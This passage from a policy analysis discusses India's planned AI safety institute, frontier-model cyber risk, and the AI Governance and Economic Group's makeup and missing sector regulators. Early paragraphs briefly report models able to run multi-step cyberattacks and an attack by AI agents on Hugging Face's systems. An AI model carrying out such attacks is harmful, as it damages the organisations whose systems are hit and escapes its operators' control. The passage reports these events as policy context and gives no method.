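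Some dangers are not tied to a particular application. If a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, an attacker abroad could use it against an Indian power company that has never bought an AI product, and no audit of Indian applications would give any warning. The Guidelines discuss loss of control, but their remedies are human approval for critical decisions and automatic circuit breakers where people would be too slow, as in high-speed trading. These help an organisation control the AI systems it runs but do not protect it from systems run by others.

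In 2026, Singh and Ravindran discussed models that could find vulnerabilities and carry out multi-step attacks, and Ravindran conceded that India had to rely on other countries' frontier models for the same abilities. In October, Shrivastava argued for proper regulation and guardrails, citing Anthropic's restricted model Mythos and an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the computer systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

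Legal powers would help with companies that want to sell in India, but an institute can test models without them. The British institute has no regulatory powers, yet it had tested five models by June 2024, according to Mohanty and Bharadwaj. At the Bletchley Park summit the year before, companies had agreed to independent testing. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, can use powers under the AI Act. An institute without such powers depends on skilled staff and on companies' willingness to give them access.

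India has limited access to the most capable AI models. Ravindran observed that two countries control that access, and said he had no good answer, though India might use the size of its market as leverage. He also noted that some open-weight models, which anyone can download, already have significant capabilities. An Indian institute could test those without anyone's permission and help banks, hospitals and power companies find and repair flaws before attackers do. It would need expert staff and computing power, and the Safe and Trusted AI budget will not buy much of either.

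An institute focused on applications can therefore deal with part of the frontier risk, but only if it has a second team working on the models themselves. In her article, Sahiba proposed that researchers continuously track emerging harms, which could include the work of such a team. But she did not say that they should test frontier models, and her stated priority was applications. That priority was reasonable for a new institute in 2024 but looks incomplete after the attacks of 2026.

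India has made more progress, mainly through diplomacy, in acting as a bridge between developed and developing countries, as she had hoped. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, a working group under Ravindran produced a governance guidance note that 22 countries endorsed. The group also planned the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tests and good practices for places with few resources. Countries did not commit enough money for the Commons to develop its own tests, so for now it will only collect existing ones. In October, after the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and incidents, Shrivastava argued that the two powers should not write the rules without India and other countries. His case would be stronger if India had an institute with published test results.

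### Coordination across government

The institute would also advise the AI Governance Group and its expert committee. The group's duties would include studying gaps in the law and issuing guidelines on companies' accountability. Seven of the fourteen institutions the Guidelines suggested as members were regulators or similar bodies, including the central bank, the competition authority and the Data Protection Board.

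On 13 April 2026 MeitY announced a rather different body, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a column that month describing the group's membership. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs the group, and his junior minister is vice chair. The Principal Scientific Adviser, who would have led the original group, is an ordinary member. Other members include the chief economic adviser, the head of NITI Aayog, the top civil servants for telecommunications, economic affairs and science, and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat.

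The AIGEG's new name reflects its wider job. Besides coordinating policy, it will assess how AI affects employment, draw up a ten-year plan for deploying AI, and sort AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that within weeks the AIGEG was also preparing to argue for a single legal framework for these companies.

No sector regulator has a seat on the AIGEG, which the IAPP column called a notable gap that had already led to public discussion. The gap matters because India's approach relies on these regulators to enforce the law. If the AIGEG puts automated lending in the "deploy" category while the Reserve Bank of India thinks banks are not ready, the disagreement may surface only after banks have spent money on automated lending.

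One reason to leave regulators out is that Parliament gave several of them independence from ministers, which a regular seat under a minister's chairmanship could weaken. A smaller group may also decide faster, and a minister can settle disputes between departments with more authority than a scientific adviser. But the government could keep these advantages by inviting regulators as observers, or by requiring the group to consult them before it classifies a use in their sector. Under the present arrangement, the minister responsible for promoting AI decides what should wait, with no guarantee that the people who handle complaints and failures will be heard.

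The expert committee is closer to the original plan. Its task is to turn technical and policy questions into advice the AIGEG can use, including on regulation and international engagement, according to Digital Watch's *India forms expert committee to support AI governance framework*. The senior civil servant at MeitY chairs it. Its members include Ravindran; Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar; and representatives of the software association NASSCOM, the Data Security Council of India and the hardware manufacturers' association MAIT. The IAPP column lists nobody from civil society, but its list may be incomplete.

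A brief and incomplete search found no comment by The Dialogue on the AIGEG or the committee. A 2023 paper by its staff relied on close coordination among regulators, which would fit better with the group the Guidelines proposed than with the one the government created. This is an inference from the 2023 paper, and The Dialogue may have taken a different view since.

The Dialogue helped organise a session on the subject, "From Guidelines to Ground: Institutional AI Safety for India and the Global South", at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi on 19 February 2026. The *Newsletter on AI, Law & Regulation* (2026), published by the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation at a law school near Delhi, is inconsistent about the other partners. The director's message lists the centre itself and Zephara AI alongside The Dialogue, while the event report lists only Project AWARE alongside it.

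The panel discussed how to turn broad safety principles into working institutions, especially in India and other developing countries. The speakers included a representative of The Dialogue, the centre's director, and representatives of Mastercard, NVIDIA, the Colombian embassy, the law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas and The Quantum Hub. The newsletter does not report what any of them said about the institute or the planned coordinating group. It shows that Sahiba was still at The Dialogue in March 2026, by then as an Associate Director.
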